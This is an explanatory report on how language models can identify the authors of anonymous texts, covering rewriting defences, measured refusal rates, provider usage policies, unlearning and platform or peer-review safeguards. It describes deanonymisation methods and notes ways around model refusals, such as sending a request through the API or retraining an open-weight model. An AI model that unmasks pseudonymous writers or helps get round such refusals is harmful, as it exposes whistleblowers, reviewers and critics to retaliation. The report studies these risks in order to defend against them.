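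| Texts | Opus 5.5, before | Opus 5.5, after | Argon, before | Argon, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.7 | 14.9 |
| Reddit comments | 16.8 | 10.4 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| Published journal reviews (about 700) | 20.8 | 14.8 | 23.5 | 15.2 |
| Stories | 20.1 | 16.4 | 18.6 | 15.8 |
| Research papers | 34.7 | 31.4 | 31.7 | 25.0 |

Rewriting prevented more than 60% of the correct answers on private reviews, but only about 10% of Opus 5.5's correct answers on papers. A paper's research problem may point to a handful of people however its authors phrase it. The large drop for private reviews is harder to explain, and it might not hold for other reviewers, because only six people wrote the reviews. If two or three of them have unusual styles, rewriting would help them more than it would help most writers.

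The most familiar authors were usually still identifiable after their stories were rewritten. Opus 5.5 gave its highest familiarity ratings to the authors who wrote 34 of the stories. It named the right author for 32 of those stories from the originals and for an average of 27.5 from the rewritten versions.

The researchers did not run this test with Claude Fable 5.2, their strongest model, which might recognise more of the rewritten texts. They also tried only one set of instructions. A writer who removed the remaining clues by hand could probably disguise their style better.

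### Why AI-written reviews are harder to attribute

In the same study, the models named the reviewer for about 15% of the journal reviews that Argon had rewritten, but for only 1% to 4% of the published journal reviews that Pangram flagged as AI-written. Why did AI prose seem to disguise reviewers so much better in the published reviews?

The reviews that Pangram had not flagged in their original form are a closer comparison. After Argon rewrote them, Opus 5.5 and Argon each still named about 25% of the reviewers, compared with 2.0% and 2.7% for the reviews that Pangram had flagged. The wording alone cannot explain this roughly tenfold gap, because an AI had worded both groups.

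The main reason is probably that a reworded review keeps its author's objections, expertise and references, while a reviewer who had a chatbot write the whole thing may have contributed almost nothing that could identify them. The two groups may also differ, since well-known specialists might be less likely to have a chatbot write their reviews. Either way, a reviewer with something specific to say can't expect the 2% figure to apply if the chatbot only rewords their review.

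### Many rewritten texts

A pseudonymous account usually has many posts, and an investigator can use all of them. Ma and colleagues repeated their Reddit test with larger batches of posts. For each of the 250 users, they made two batches of up to 16 posts, and the authorship program tried to match each user's first batch with the second. This table shows how often the right user was among the program's top eight matches.

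| Posts in each batch | Original | Each post rewritten alone | Rewrites chosen together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 14.5% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 35.9% | 11.8% |
| 8 | 100% | 53.3% | 31.8% |
| 16 | 100% | 75.1% | 60.7% |

Bayes' theorem, which Mosteller and Wallace applied to the *Federalist* papers, shows why it is not enough to make each post safe on its own. With 250 candidates, the odds on the right one start at 1 to 249. Suppose the evidence in each rewritten post still favours the true author, but only by 1.5 to 1. After one post the odds are 1.5 to 249, a probability of 0.6%, so that post would seem safe if checked alone. If the posts are independent, the ratios multiply, and 16 posts favour the author by 1.5¹⁶, or about 657 to 1. This raises the odds to 657 to 249, a probability of 73%.

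Real posts are not fully independent, so the evidence usually builds up more slowly than this. But if a rewriting program leaves the same small trace in every post, each new post gives the investigator more evidence. Facts accumulate in the same way, such as when one post mentions quail and another mentions Cardiff.

To counter this, Ma and colleagues choose the rewritten versions together. Their program summarises each post, has a language model write four new versions from the summary, and discards the two that are closest in style to the original. It then goes through the batch post by post, trying the remaining versions and preferring those that give the whole batch a low score:

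score = 0.6 × (similarity to the same user's other batch) − 0.4 × (similarity to the closest batches by other users)

The first term separates the user's two batches, and the second keeps each batch close to other people's writing so that it doesn't stand out. With 16 posts, this lowered the success rate from 75.1% to 60.7% and barely changed the scores for meaning and fluency. The program measures similarity with the same embedding model that the attacker uses, which could make the defence look better than it is, but it also worked against a separate attack based on counts of words and letter sequences. With 16 posts, that attack put the right user in the top eight 22% of the time for the disguised versions, compared with 79% for the originals.

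Even so, a whistleblower with a 61% chance of appearing on a list of eight is poorly protected. The method also chooses all of a user's posts at once, whereas a real blogger can't change what readers have already copied. Ma and colleagues warn that making an account resemble its neighbours could lead somebody to blame a neighbour for the account's posts.

Many pseudonymous writers also publish under their own names, usually in another form. Ma and colleagues tested a defence on 500 journalists by rewriting either their tweets or their articles and leaving the other unaltered for the attacker to compare. With the better version of the defence, the attacker's top eight candidates included the right journalist 5.0% to 7.5% of the time, compared with 1.6% by chance. The published comparison has no figure for tweets and articles when neither was rewritten, so it isn't clear how much of this protection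 came from rewriting and how much from the change of form.

### Costs

A writer who has a model rewrite everything may lose the voice that readers come for. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that online texts varied less in linguistic complexity after ChatGPT was launched, and that heavier use of language models predicted a further fall in variety. The timing alone does not prove that the models were responsible, but when the researchers had models rewrite texts, the styles became more alike while the meaning stayed much the same. Rewriting protects writers by making their style more like other people's, so a writer cannot have both strong protection and a distinctive style.

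Readers may also suspect that AI wrote the whole text. Desai and colleagues had models judge texts in which a person supplied the ideas but an AI wrote or reworded the prose. Six leading closed models (those whose weights are not public) classified the prose as AI-written 77% to 81% of the time. Some of these texts had only light edits, which in one collection changed a median of 2% of the words. The same models recognised the ideas as human at least 96% of the time. A hostile reader, such as a company facing an employee's complaint, could cite the first result to dismiss the text as machine-made and omit the second.

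Using a commercial chatbot means giving the provider the original draft, often through an account in the writer's own name. The provider has stronger evidence of who wrote the text than any stylometric test could produce, and a court or government agency may be able to demand it. An ordinary chat app may also lack the limits on training and storage that Desai and colleagues had for their tests. A small model on the writer's own computer avoids the problem, which makes Wang's results on such models more useful.

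Rewriting new posts also doesn't disguise old ones. Desai and colleagues point out that deleting posts doesn't remove what a model has already learned about their writer. A company can retire a model, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded. If nobody has copied a post, deleting it may still keep it out of the training data for later models. Deletion also leaves less for later investigators to collect.

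### What to expect from each measure

| Measure | Reasonable expectation |
|---|---|
| Changing style by hand | Some protection for one short text, mainly against software that measures style. Hard to maintain for a whole blog. |
| Having a model reword a text | Strong protection against conventional stylometry, partial protection against the best language models. Little help for famous authors. |
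| Rewording every post | More posts needed before a match, but no lasting safety for an active account. |
| Leaving out or changing personal facts | Good protection against matching by profile if the writer starts with the first post. Useless if the message depends on those facts. |
| Deleting old posts | Less evidence for future investigators and perhaps for future models. No effect on existing models or saved copies. |
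| Opening a new account | A fresh start only if the subjects, personal details and habits of style change too. |

Writing less also helps. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000 words, though each group had only about 30 stories and the longer ones may have had better-known authors. For an account with hundreds of posts, the total amount of text matters more than the length of any one post.

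These measures work best for someone who has published little and needs to post one sensitive text. If she rewords it on her own computer and leaves out every unnecessary detail, a model probably won't be able to identify her from memory, but her employer might still recognise her from the events she describes. A columnist with a large archive should assume that a strong model can identify her unsigned work on her usual subjects, even after a thorough rewrite.

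## Should models refuse to identify authors?

Writers who rewrite their texts to stay anonymous have to do all the work themselves. AI companies could help by having their models decline to name authors. At present the models rarely decline, and the companies' privacy rules don't mention authorship. Stricter refusals would also turn away people with good reasons to ask, including writers who want to know whether a draft would reveal who they are.

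### What models do now

Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused more often than the other models that Desai and colleagues tested, but on fewer than 2% of documents. That figure includes written refusals and answers that Anthropic's systems blocked. In other cases, the models completed their analysis but gave the author as "anonymous". With those cases included, Fable 5.2 named nobody for 6.9% of documents and Opus 5.5 for 6.0%.

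Concern for privacy explains only a minority of these cases. Fable 5.2 refused in writing 11 times and answered "anonymous" 151 times, and only 50 of these 162 responses mentioned privacy or the risk of naming the wrong person. Most of the "anonymous" answers cited a lack of evidence. It is less clear why 24 requests to Fable 5.2 were blocked. Of these, 20 concerned published journal reviews, most of them signed, and only three concerned Reddit comments. Anthropic has extra safeguards on Fable for biology, which some of the reviews presumably discuss, so the science, rather than the request for a name, may have triggered the filters.

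The same model declined far more often inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, where it gave no answer for 323 of the 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 through the API. The model's weights are presumably the same in both places, so the difference probably comes from outside the model. Claude Code adds its own instructions to each request, and Anthropic may also filter the two routes differently.

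Anthropic can evidently make the model decline more often without retraining it. But a safeguard that covers only one product is easy to avoid. If Claude Code refuses, the user can send the same comment through the API for a few cents, and anyone checking thousands of accounts would probably use the API anyway. Training the model to refuse would cover every product that uses it, and so would a filter on all of Anthropic's traffic.

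Neither figure covers the ordinary chat app, where a jealous former partner would be most likely to try to unmask someone. Claude identified the journalist Kelsey Piper there in April 2026, but she was testing it on her own drafts and is well known.

### What the written rules cover

Anthropic has the most specific rule. Its *Usage Policy* forbids customers to identify, unmask or locate people "from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

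This rule depends on the customer's purpose, which the model usually can't detect. A hotel owner who is just curious about a bad review and one who plans to threaten the guest may type the same question. The policy also exempts journalism and content moderation, unless someone uses them as cover for a banned purpose.

Under another rule, an employer that uses Claude for a recommendation about disciplining or dismissing a worker must have a qualified person review it and must tell the worker that AI played a part. But the rule excludes internal research that stops short of a recommendation, so a hospital that fired a nurse after using Claude only to find out who wrote the posts could argue that it didn't have to tell her about Claude's role.

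OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, ban attempts to compromise other people's privacy, including by profiling them or distributing their private information without permission. The policies don't mention unmasking or specify whether the name behind a pseudonym counts as private information, though it seems to. If it does, this rule is broader than Anthropic's, because it applies even when the customer means no harm.

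Besides usage policies for customers, OpenAI publishes instructions for its models. The *Model Spec* (October 2025) tells them not to reveal private details about people, even if anyone could find those details on the web. Neither users nor outside developers can override this instruction, so it should apply through the API as well as in ChatGPT. The examples concern contact details rather than authorship. For instance, a model may give out a mayor's office number but not her personal mobile number.

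The specification does let a model work on private material that the user supplies, for example by turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet. That exception wouldn't cover naming who wrote a pasted post, because the model may return only what was already in the material. On a strict reading, OpenAI's models should therefore decline to unmask a private person. But GPT-6.1 Sol almost never declined in Desai and colleagues' tests. It may not treat authorship as private, or it may not follow the instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully reflect the specification. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to the specification on August 18, 2026, which dealt mainly with teenagers and false premises, and list no change on privacy.

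Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars customers from generating content that tracks or monitors people without their consent, or that uses personal data without "legally-required consent". The second rule adds little to the law, which in Europe may already require a legal basis for unmasking someone. ConductAtlas' *Google Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* notes that Google may allow exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm.

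It is unclear whether the 2026 research has influenced these policies. Anthropic's and OpenAI's current policies took effect shortly before Desai and colleagues published on November 24, but the researchers had told both companies about their findings in advance. OpenAI's list of recent changes covers topics such as training rival models, protecting children and national security, but not identifying people. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, from August 2025, summarised its restrictions as covering surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring. The company's current policy is more specific about pseudonymous activity but doesn't explain why. The companies almost certainly know about the problem, since one of Lermen and colleagues' co-authors works at Anthropic and one of Desai and colleagues' works at Google DeepMind.

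Vague rules can also hinder the researchers who study unmasking. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared five providers' terms as of November 2025. They found that the terms varied widely in strictness and specificity, with particular complications for security research, computational social science and psychology. OpenAI's current policies ban "unsolicited safety testing" but allow model evaluation and benchmarking, and measuring how often GPT can name bloggers could count as either.

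### Four requests

Suppose that four people ask a chatbot who wrote something:

- A student asks about a disputed Elizabethan sonnet.
- A woman asks who is sending her harassing emails.
- A restaurant owner asks who runs a throwaway account that criticises his kitchen.
- A blogger pastes in her own unpublished draft and asks whether the model can tell who wrote it.

The model should clearly help the student and should probably not help the restaurant owner. The other two requests are difficult because the owner can imitate them. He can describe the critic as a harasser, or paste in the critic's posts and call them his own draft. OpenAI's *Model Spec* addresses a similar trick. If a user asks a model to persuade him to change his vote, it may give general arguments but not arguments tailored to him, because anyone could pose as the person they wanted to manipulate.

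The table shows what each policy would do.

| Policy | Sonnet | Harassing email | Critic's account | Own draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all attribution | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Refuse only for private people | Answered | Refused, unless the sender is a published author | Refused, unless the critic is a published author | Answered only for published authors |
| Discuss style but name nobody | Partly answered | Clues but no name | Clues, which may be enough | Mostly answered |
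| Require a stated purpose | Answered | Answered | Answered if the owner lies | Answered |
| Require verified access | Answered if the student qualifies | Answered for an approved expert | Refused | Answered only after an identity check |
| Limit bulk use and monitor accounts | Answered | Answered | Answered | Answered |

**Refusing all attribution** is the simplest policy to explain and test. It protects the critic, but it prevents historians and literary scholars from using models to attribute works like the sonnet, where refusing protects no one because the author has been dead for centuries. It would also keep writers from finding out how easily models can identify them. Piper could warn other people only because Claude answered her. If public models all refused, governments and companies with unrestricted models could still identify authors.

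A woman who asks a model to identify the sender of harassing emails loses less from a refusal than she might expect. Even a confident answer may be wrong, and her harasser has probably published too little for a model to recognise their writing. The email provider's records are better evidence, and the police can ask for them.

One compromise is to refuse only when the author is a private person, but the model would have to work out who wrote a text before it could decide whether to refuse. If it answered "I don't know" about strangers and "I can't say" about people it recognised, a restaurant owner who got the second answer about a pseudonymous critic would learn that the critic had a public record of writing. To avoid this, the model would need to use the same words in both cases.

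The distinction is also in the wrong place, because published authors sometimes want to be anonymous too. J. K. Rowling was already famous when she published as Robert Galbraith. A columnist with cancer may post on a patients' forum under a throwaway name. A better test would be whether the author has put their name to the particular text, though the model often can't know this about a new text.

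Naming authors also risks false accusations. A model allowed to name only published authors could still wrongly attribute an unpublished student's hostile review to a prominent specialist, while the student remained protected from identification.

**Discussing style without naming anyone** suits the blogger best. She already knows who wrote the draft and needs a list of the details that make it recognisable. Scholars would also learn something useful about the sonnet, but not who wrote it.

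However, a description can identify someone almost as well as a name. If the model tells the restaurant owner that his critic seems to be a pastry chef who trained in Lyon and left a job in the spring, he can work out who it is. The rule would therefore have to cover guesses about the author's life as well as names. It would also have to cover comparisons, because he could paste in a former employee's emails and ask whether the style matched. But the woman who received the harassing emails might want to make the same comparison with her former partner's letters.

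**Requiring a stated purpose** stops only people who are honest about bad intentions, though a false statement might help the provider justify closing an account after a victim complains. OpenAI forbids its own models from asking users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse.

**Verified access** is harder to cheat, and the companies already use it for other dangerous abilities. Anthropic lets customers apply for looser safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 2026 describes two tiers of access for approved security defenders. A similar scheme could admit forensic linguists, historians and newspapers, and require them to record why they wanted each name.

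The checks would be worst for the people who most need anonymity. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* (2026) reports that since July 2026, Anthropic has been able to ask consumer-plan users for government identification and biometric data. An outside company, Persona, processes this data. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that an earlier security incident involving Persona left about 2,500 files accessible, though it is unclear how sensitive they were. A whistleblower who wanted to test her draft under such a scheme would have to send both her passport and her draft to the same provider.

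Verified access could also favour the most powerful searchers. OpenAI considers national security and law enforcement uses case by case, and Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with government customers. Both companies attach conditions, and OpenAI's exclude mass domestic surveillance. Even so, an agency trying to identify its critics might get approval more easily than the critics would.

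**Limiting bulk use and monitoring accounts** would let all four requests through, including the restaurant owner's. This approach is aimed at somebody who wants to put names to 10,000 accounts. A model handling one conversation can't detect such a project, but the provider can notice that one customer has submitted thousands of strangers' comments with the same question.

The companies already monitor for misuse in general. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or ban customers who break its rules, and it forbids them to spread malicious activity over several accounts to avoid detection. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes automated checks and human review for misuse, including attempts to generate content that violates privacy. OpenAI also monitors for misuse and lets customers appeal. The companies don't explain in these documents whether they look for repeated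 requests to identify authors.

Forum moderators looking for sock puppets would trigger the same alarms, as would researchers like Desai and colleagues. Monitoring can also create a new risk if the provider stores the unsigned texts with the model's guesses about who wrote them, because a government could demand the collection. The provider could avoid most of that risk by counting each customer's attribution requests without keeping the texts or the answers, but alarms would then be harder to investigate.

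The best policy is probably a combination. By default, a model would answer questions about historical texts and about work its author has signed. For any other text, it would discuss the style but not name or describe the author. A writer checking a draft could also get a rating of how recognisable it was, without a name. Approved experts could ask for more, and the provider would limit bulk requests from everyone else. The student and the blogger would get most of what they wanted, and the restaurant owner would learn at most that his critic had probably published a lot. The woman who received the harassing emails would have to go to the police or an approved expert, which is a serious drawback if the police ignore her.

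### Are refusals worth having if people can avoid them?

Account linking can be divided into tasks that each look harmless, so a rule against naming authors may never apply. Open-weight models are a further problem because no provider monitors a model that somebody runs on their own computer, and that person can retrain it to stop refusing. However, these models still recall far fewer authors than the best closed ones.

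Refusals can still protect people from searchers who have little skill or patience. Somebody who has just read a harsh review of his paper may paste the review into a chatbot and ask who wrote it. If the chatbot refuses, he has to find another model or set up an API account, and he may calm down before he does. Practical obscurity worked in much the same way, by making identification too much trouble for most people.

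Neither Desai and colleagues nor Lermen and colleagues studied what users do after a refusal, so how many would give up is a guess. Some would turn to a less careful model, which may also be less accurate. In Desai and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash named the right reviewer for only about 5% of the ICML reviews but reported the highest average confidence of any model. An angry author who switched to it would be more likely to go after the wrong reviewer. This risk gives developers a reason to agree on similar rules, but it hardly justifies having the most accurate models answer everyone.

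The friction that refusals add does much less to stop a well-funded government or an employer with a technical department. Pseudonymous writers who expect that kind of searcher cannot rely on refusals at all.

### Changing what a model learns

A model that refuses to name an author still has the knowledge in its weights. Developers could try to keep it from learning who wrote what, or remove the knowledge afterwards. Desai and colleagues didn't train or alter any models, so their results offer only indirect evidence about how well either approach would work.

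The simplest measure is to remove usernames from forum posts before training. Identification probably depends on the link between a name and a body of text. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon identified 58% to 61% of texts by writers whose names or usernames they rated most familiar, and 1% to 4% of texts by those they rated as unknown. For the ICML reviewers, the researchers counted how often each name appeared close to the name of a major machine-learning conference in Dolma, an open collection of training text. That count had a correlation of 0.31 with the share of a person's reviews that Fable 5.2 attributed correctly, compared with 0.13 for the number of papers and 0.11 for citations. These correlations are modest, and Dolma is only a stand-in for Anthropic's unpublished training data, but the results suggest that where a name appears matters more than how much its owner has published.

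The effect of removing usernames would depend on how the developer did it. If each username were replaced with a permanent code, the model could still learn how user 48213 writes, and somebody who knew that one post was by that user might get the model to recognise the user's other posts. A new code for every comment would remove the link between a user's comments, but the model could no longer learn who was replying to whom in a discussion. The software would also have to find usernames that other users mention in their comments.

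A developer could measure the effect by training two small models on the same forum, one with usernames and one without, and asking both to identify who wrote new comments. The results might not carry over fully to much larger models, but the experiment would take much less compute than retraining a frontier model.

None of this would protect people whom a model recognises from work they published under their own names. A developer could delete bylines as well, but then the model wouldn't know who wrote a scientific paper or a novel, which users often have good reason to ask.

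**Excluding whole sources** would be a bigger sacrifice, because the model would lose the text along with the names. Desai and colleagues suspect that developers value programming forums for improving a model's coding and would be reluctant to exclude them. Excluding support groups for patients or abuse survivors is easier to justify.

The private ICML reviews should have been absent from the training data, just as if a developer had excluded them on purpose. Fable 5.2 could still name who wrote more than half of them because it had been trained on the reviewers' other writing. Excluding a support group's posts from training would therefore protect members who write nowhere else, but not a member who also has a busy public blog.

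Excluding a site from training data also requires excluding copies of its text. Anthropic's *Model training notice* says that the company's web crawler doesn't access password-protected pages and obeys sites that ask it not to collect their text. But Anthropic also trains on datasets gathered by other organisations, some bought and some openly available. Text from a forum that blocks the crawler could still reach the model through one of these datasets, unless Anthropic checked for it.

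**Unlearning** means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Of these measures, only unlearning could help writers whom an existing model can already identify, and it would avoid retraining the model from scratch. But it is hard to tell whether a model has lost information or only stopped producing it.

Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 identified none of the comments from Reddit accounts it rated as unfamiliar when it ran at low, medium or high reasoning effort, but about 8% of them at maximum effort. A developer who tested unlearning at an ordinary setting might conclude that the model could no longer identify these people, when a user could still get their usernames by raising the effort. The test should therefore use maximum effort, and it should ask the model to identify who wrote new texts as well as to rate how well it knows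 a name.

Unlearning also requires someone to decide whom the model should forget. If writers have to apply, a blogger must tell the company which pseudonym is hers and perhaps prove it, which creates a record of the link she wants to hide. A company could avoid this by making the model forget every username from a forum. That would be a much larger change to the model, and the company would have to check that it hadn't damaged what the model had learned from the posts.

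## What can platforms and institutions that promise anonymity do?

AI companies can make their own models decline to name authors, but they can't control how people use models with downloadable weights. Forums, journals, research archives and whistleblower hotlines control who can read a text, how much of the writer's other work appears alongside it, and whether outsiders see the original wording.

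A platform can make it harder to collect the posts needed to match one account against many others. But a model that can recognise a writer from what it learned in training needs only the text in question, so any post the public can read is exposed. Platforms and institutions also cannot take back what people have already copied or what existing models have already learned.

### Forums and social networks

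| Measure | What it makes harder | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limits and scraping detection | Collecting a large pool of candidates | Outside apps, search engines and independent researchers get less |
| Restricted bulk exports | Downloading that pool ready-made | Researchers can't easily study or preserve the site |
| Hidden post histories | Reading everything one account has written | Users can't easily check whether someone is a troll or a bot |
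| A separate identity for each thread or community | Combining clues from different posts | Nobody builds a reputation, and banned users return more easily |
| Expiry of old posts | Collecting a long archive | Old answers vanish from search, and replies lose their context |
| Removing usernames from data licensed for AI training | Teaching future models who wrote what | Models and researchers can't follow who is replying to whom |

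Lermen and colleagues recommend the first two measures, but a rate limit has to be strict to slow down bulk copying much. If a platform allows 100 requests a minute and returns 100 posts for each, someone could copy 200 posts from each of 89,000 accounts, the size of the Hacker News pool in their experiment, in about 30 hours. A limit of one request a minute would stretch that to four months, but it would also break many ordinary apps.

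A platform can't rely on having many users to keep them anonymous either. Lermen and colleagues estimate that with a million candidates, their method would find about 35% of users at 90% precision, compared with 67% in a pool of 10,000. They extrapolated from much smaller pools and warn that the margin of error is large.

Reddit and X restricted access to their data in 2023, mainly for commercial reasons. X ended free access to its API, and Reddit began charging heavy users and cut off Pushshift, an archive that researchers had relied on for years. Many academic projects stopped as a result. But people had already downloaded Pushshift's files, so the restriction mostly protects later posts. Hacker News, by contrast, offers a free public API that covers every account's comments.

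Since June 2025, Reddit has let users hide some or all of their posts and comments from their profile pages. Reddit said people may not want everyone to see all of their interests. The setting protects only people who find it, because the default hasn't changed, as Perez (2025) reported in *Reddit now lets you hide content, like posts and comments*.

It would help Kit, the invented cook, against a curious reader who clicks on her name, but not much against someone who has copied whole forums. Her username still appears beside each post, so a program can group her posts together.

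The setting also has a drawback for other users. Stuff's *Reddit users hide what deviants they are* (2025) complains that people can no longer look up the history of someone who posts snide replies. Moderators can still see a user's full history for 28 days after the user posts in their community or writes to them, according to Social Media Today.

Giving each user a new name in every thread would protect Kit better, since nobody could connect her posts about her quail with those about her night shifts, but the names must be random. Economics Job Market Rumors, an anonymous forum for economists, computed its usernames partly from each poster's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. Lermen and colleagues describe how Ederer and colleagues (2024) exploited a weakness in this scheme to recover the addresses behind 66% of posts.

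Even a sound scheme is awkward to run. In *An idea on how to allow anonymous posts comments without ruining Tildes*, a discussion on the small forum Tildes, a developer worries that people who post anonymously could give themselves away when they reply. He suggests barring users from posting both anonymously and under their usual name in the same topic. Another user objects to allowing anonymous posts at all, arguing that he shouldn't say anything he wouldn't say under a pseudonym. Under its guidelines, Hacker News accepts throwaway accounts for sensitive information but asks people not to create them routinely, because a community needs identities that others can relate to.

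Platforms also have reasons to reveal more about their users. In November 2025, X began showing the country where an account is based. This exposed some accounts that had posed as locals when discussing another country's politics, but it also gives anyone trying to unmask a pseudonymous user one more clue.

Deleting old posts can protect people who wrote carelessly years ago. The social network Mastodon lets users set their old posts to delete automatically. Hacker News avoids deleting whole histories because that would leave gaps in other people's conversations, though its moderators help individuals who ask. Deletion doesn't help if readers have saved copies. "Q" began posting on 4chan, a message board that deletes old threads, but followers preserved the messages, and researchers later analysed thousands of them.

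Reddit has licensed its posts to Google and OpenAI since 2024. It could remove usernames before handing over the data, and could do so more thoroughly than an AI company because it has a complete list of them. This would help only if developers didn't get the same posts, with usernames attached, from older copies or by crawling the site.

### Peer review

Journals and conferences can decide who sees a review, when, and in what form.

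Publishing reviews lets readers judge how carefully experts examined a paper. ICLR publishes them for its submissions, and *Nature* does so by default for papers submitted since June 2025, though reviewers can remain anonymous. But publication also lets anyone give a review to a model and ask who wrote it. Large conferences often require authors to review, so an anonymous reviewer may have a paper in the same public collection that a model could compare with the review.

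Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, tested whether software could find that paper. They took 298 reviews from F1000, a publisher whose reviewers sign their reports, and removed the names. For each review, the software ranked a pool of typically about 414 papers from the same broad field. It first compared the review's content and style with each paper's abstract and with its authors' replies to their own reviewers. A language model then reread the top 20 candidates.

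| Method | Reviewer's own paper ranked first | In top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| With GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model | 34.6% | 63.4% |
| With Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.3% | 64.8% |
| With GPT-6 Astra | 56.4% | 66.4% |

The whole test cost $2.74 with Luna and $143 with Astra. Opus 5.5 declined 9.2% of the comparisons on safety grounds but still outperformed Luna. The top-10 figures are similar because the right paper was among the 20 candidates for only 67.4% of reviews.

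A correct match points to a paper's whole team, whose names may become public if the conference accepts the paper. The rates could be lower at a real conference. In the test, every reviewer had a paper in the pool, had no reason to disguise their style, and had personally written the reply the software used. Conference replies usually come from a whole team, and a large conference has thousands of submissions.

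Wang and Luo urge conferences to consider how the documents they release could be combined. Withholding authors' replies would help only a little, because software given just the titles and abstracts still put the right paper in the top ten for 54.7% of reviews. Waiting to publish reviews until after the decisions would help more, because outsiders couldn't use a public review to pressure its writer while the outcome was still open, as happened after the OpenReview leak. But someone could still identify the reviewer afterwards, so the delay protects the decision better than the reviewer. The paper's authors, who are the most likely to hold a grudge, have to receive the review in any case.

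If anonymity is failing, journals could ask all reviewers to sign their reviews, but they might lose some reviewers. In 1999 van Rooyen and colleagues reported a randomised trial at the *BMJ*, in which reviews were about equally good whether or not the authors would learn the reviewer's name. However, 35% of the reviewers who were asked to be identified declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. In *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, Weinberg (2026) observes that signing is typically a privilege of senior academics with secure jobs, and he doesn't expect many others to join them. Yet early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, nearly always unpaid, as Verma (2026) notes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* AAAI received almost 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, and a conference of that size could hardly manage without early-career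 reviewers.

AI rewriting is another option, though the text still reflects the author's expertise. When Wang and Luo had a model paraphrase the reviews into neutral academic English, the share of reviews for which the software ranked the right paper in its top ten fell from 63.4% to 49.7%. The information the software got from style dropped from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, while the information from content barely changed, from 1.12 to 1.09 bits.

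Allowing reviewers to use AI seems to do little harm to decisions. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) describes an experiment at ICML 2026 in which the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on language models and others to a policy that allowed limited help. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores or on which papers the conference accepted. A conference could go further and have a model on its own servers rewrite every review, with the reviewer approving the result. No reviewer would then stand out for disguising their style, but authors would get blander reviews, and careless approval could let errors through.

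Having reviewers give short answers to fixed questions would also reveal less of their style. So would having an editor merge several reviews into one letter, as the journal *eLife* did for years. Authors lose detail in both cases, and a merged letter can hide how much the reviewers disagreed. Some journals let reviewers send confidential comments to the editor, which keeps the most recognisable criticism from the authors but prevents them from answering it.

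Conferences could also forbid authors to ask a model who reviewed them. A reader commenting on Weinberg's post argues that blind review in philosophy already works partly as an honour system, because reviewers can often find out who wrote a paper but many choose not to look. Gloire and Mitra are less optimistic because a search that once took effort now takes seconds. The ICML experiment gives their view some support, since 22.5% of respondents who were banned from using a language model admitted in an anonymous survey afterwards that they had used one anyway. That figure is only a rough guide, because fewer than one in ten reviewers answered the survey and using a model to save work is a different temptation from trying to identify a critic. A rule would still let organisers punish authors who threaten a reviewer or publish a reviewer's name.

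The most radical option is to have AI write the reviews, which leaves no human reviewer to unmask. For its 2026 conference, AAAI added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews of quantitative social science papers were better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. They also cite two smaller comparisons in medicine that reached opposite conclusions. Verma warns that machine evaluation could harm science. Authors might also learn to manipulate AI reviewers by writing for them, as Ananya (2026) reports in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*.

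Academics disagree about how urgent this is. Weinberg quotes Kelsey Piper's view that anonymous peer review "does not look like it will hold up any longer". Gloire and Mitra describe its anonymity as weakening gradually rather than failing completely, and the effect may vary by field. In their tests, a model's shortlist included the right author for about 66% of medical papers and 58% of computer science papers. Desai and colleagues published in late November 2026, after ICML, ACL and NeurIPS had finished that year's reviews, so these conferences could not apply the findings before 2027.

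For now, conferences have good reason to keep reviews anonymous, since even weak anonymity protects reviewers from people who would not bother to investigate. They should also tell reviewers that a determined author may be able to identify them. Delaying publication, offering a rewriting tool and punishing retaliation would all reduce the risk with modest drawbacks.

### Interviews and surveys

Publishers of research data usually remove names before release, but other details can still identify people. Lermen and colleagues cite the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender is unique for 87% of the US population. For tables, publishers can use k-anonymity, which means making the identifying columns less specific until each person's record matches at least k − 1 others in those columns.

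An interview has no such columns. Suppose a marine biologist describes how she tagged limpets with dental cement to study a heatwave. Even if the publisher removes her name and university, the transcript still describes a project that perhaps only one team in the world has carried out. The publisher could make the details vague enough to match four other interviews, but the transcript would then be of little use.

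It is hard to predict how much risk remains after text is anonymised. Lermen and colleagues cite one study in which commercial redaction tools left revealing details in medical records and chatbot conversations, and another in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. They suggest that researchers test whether AI agents can identify anyone in a dataset before releasing it, since a release can't be undone.

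The publisher is well placed to do this. It knows who took part, so it can check every answer, unlike the outside teams that identified scientists in Anthropic's interviews. A reasonable test, which is a proposal based on the attacks described earlier, would have four parts:

- Ask a strong model to name each participant from memory, at its highest reasoning effort.
- Have an agent with web access try to identify each participant.
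- Give a model a list of people whom an insider might suspect, such as everybody in the participant's department, and ask for the best match.
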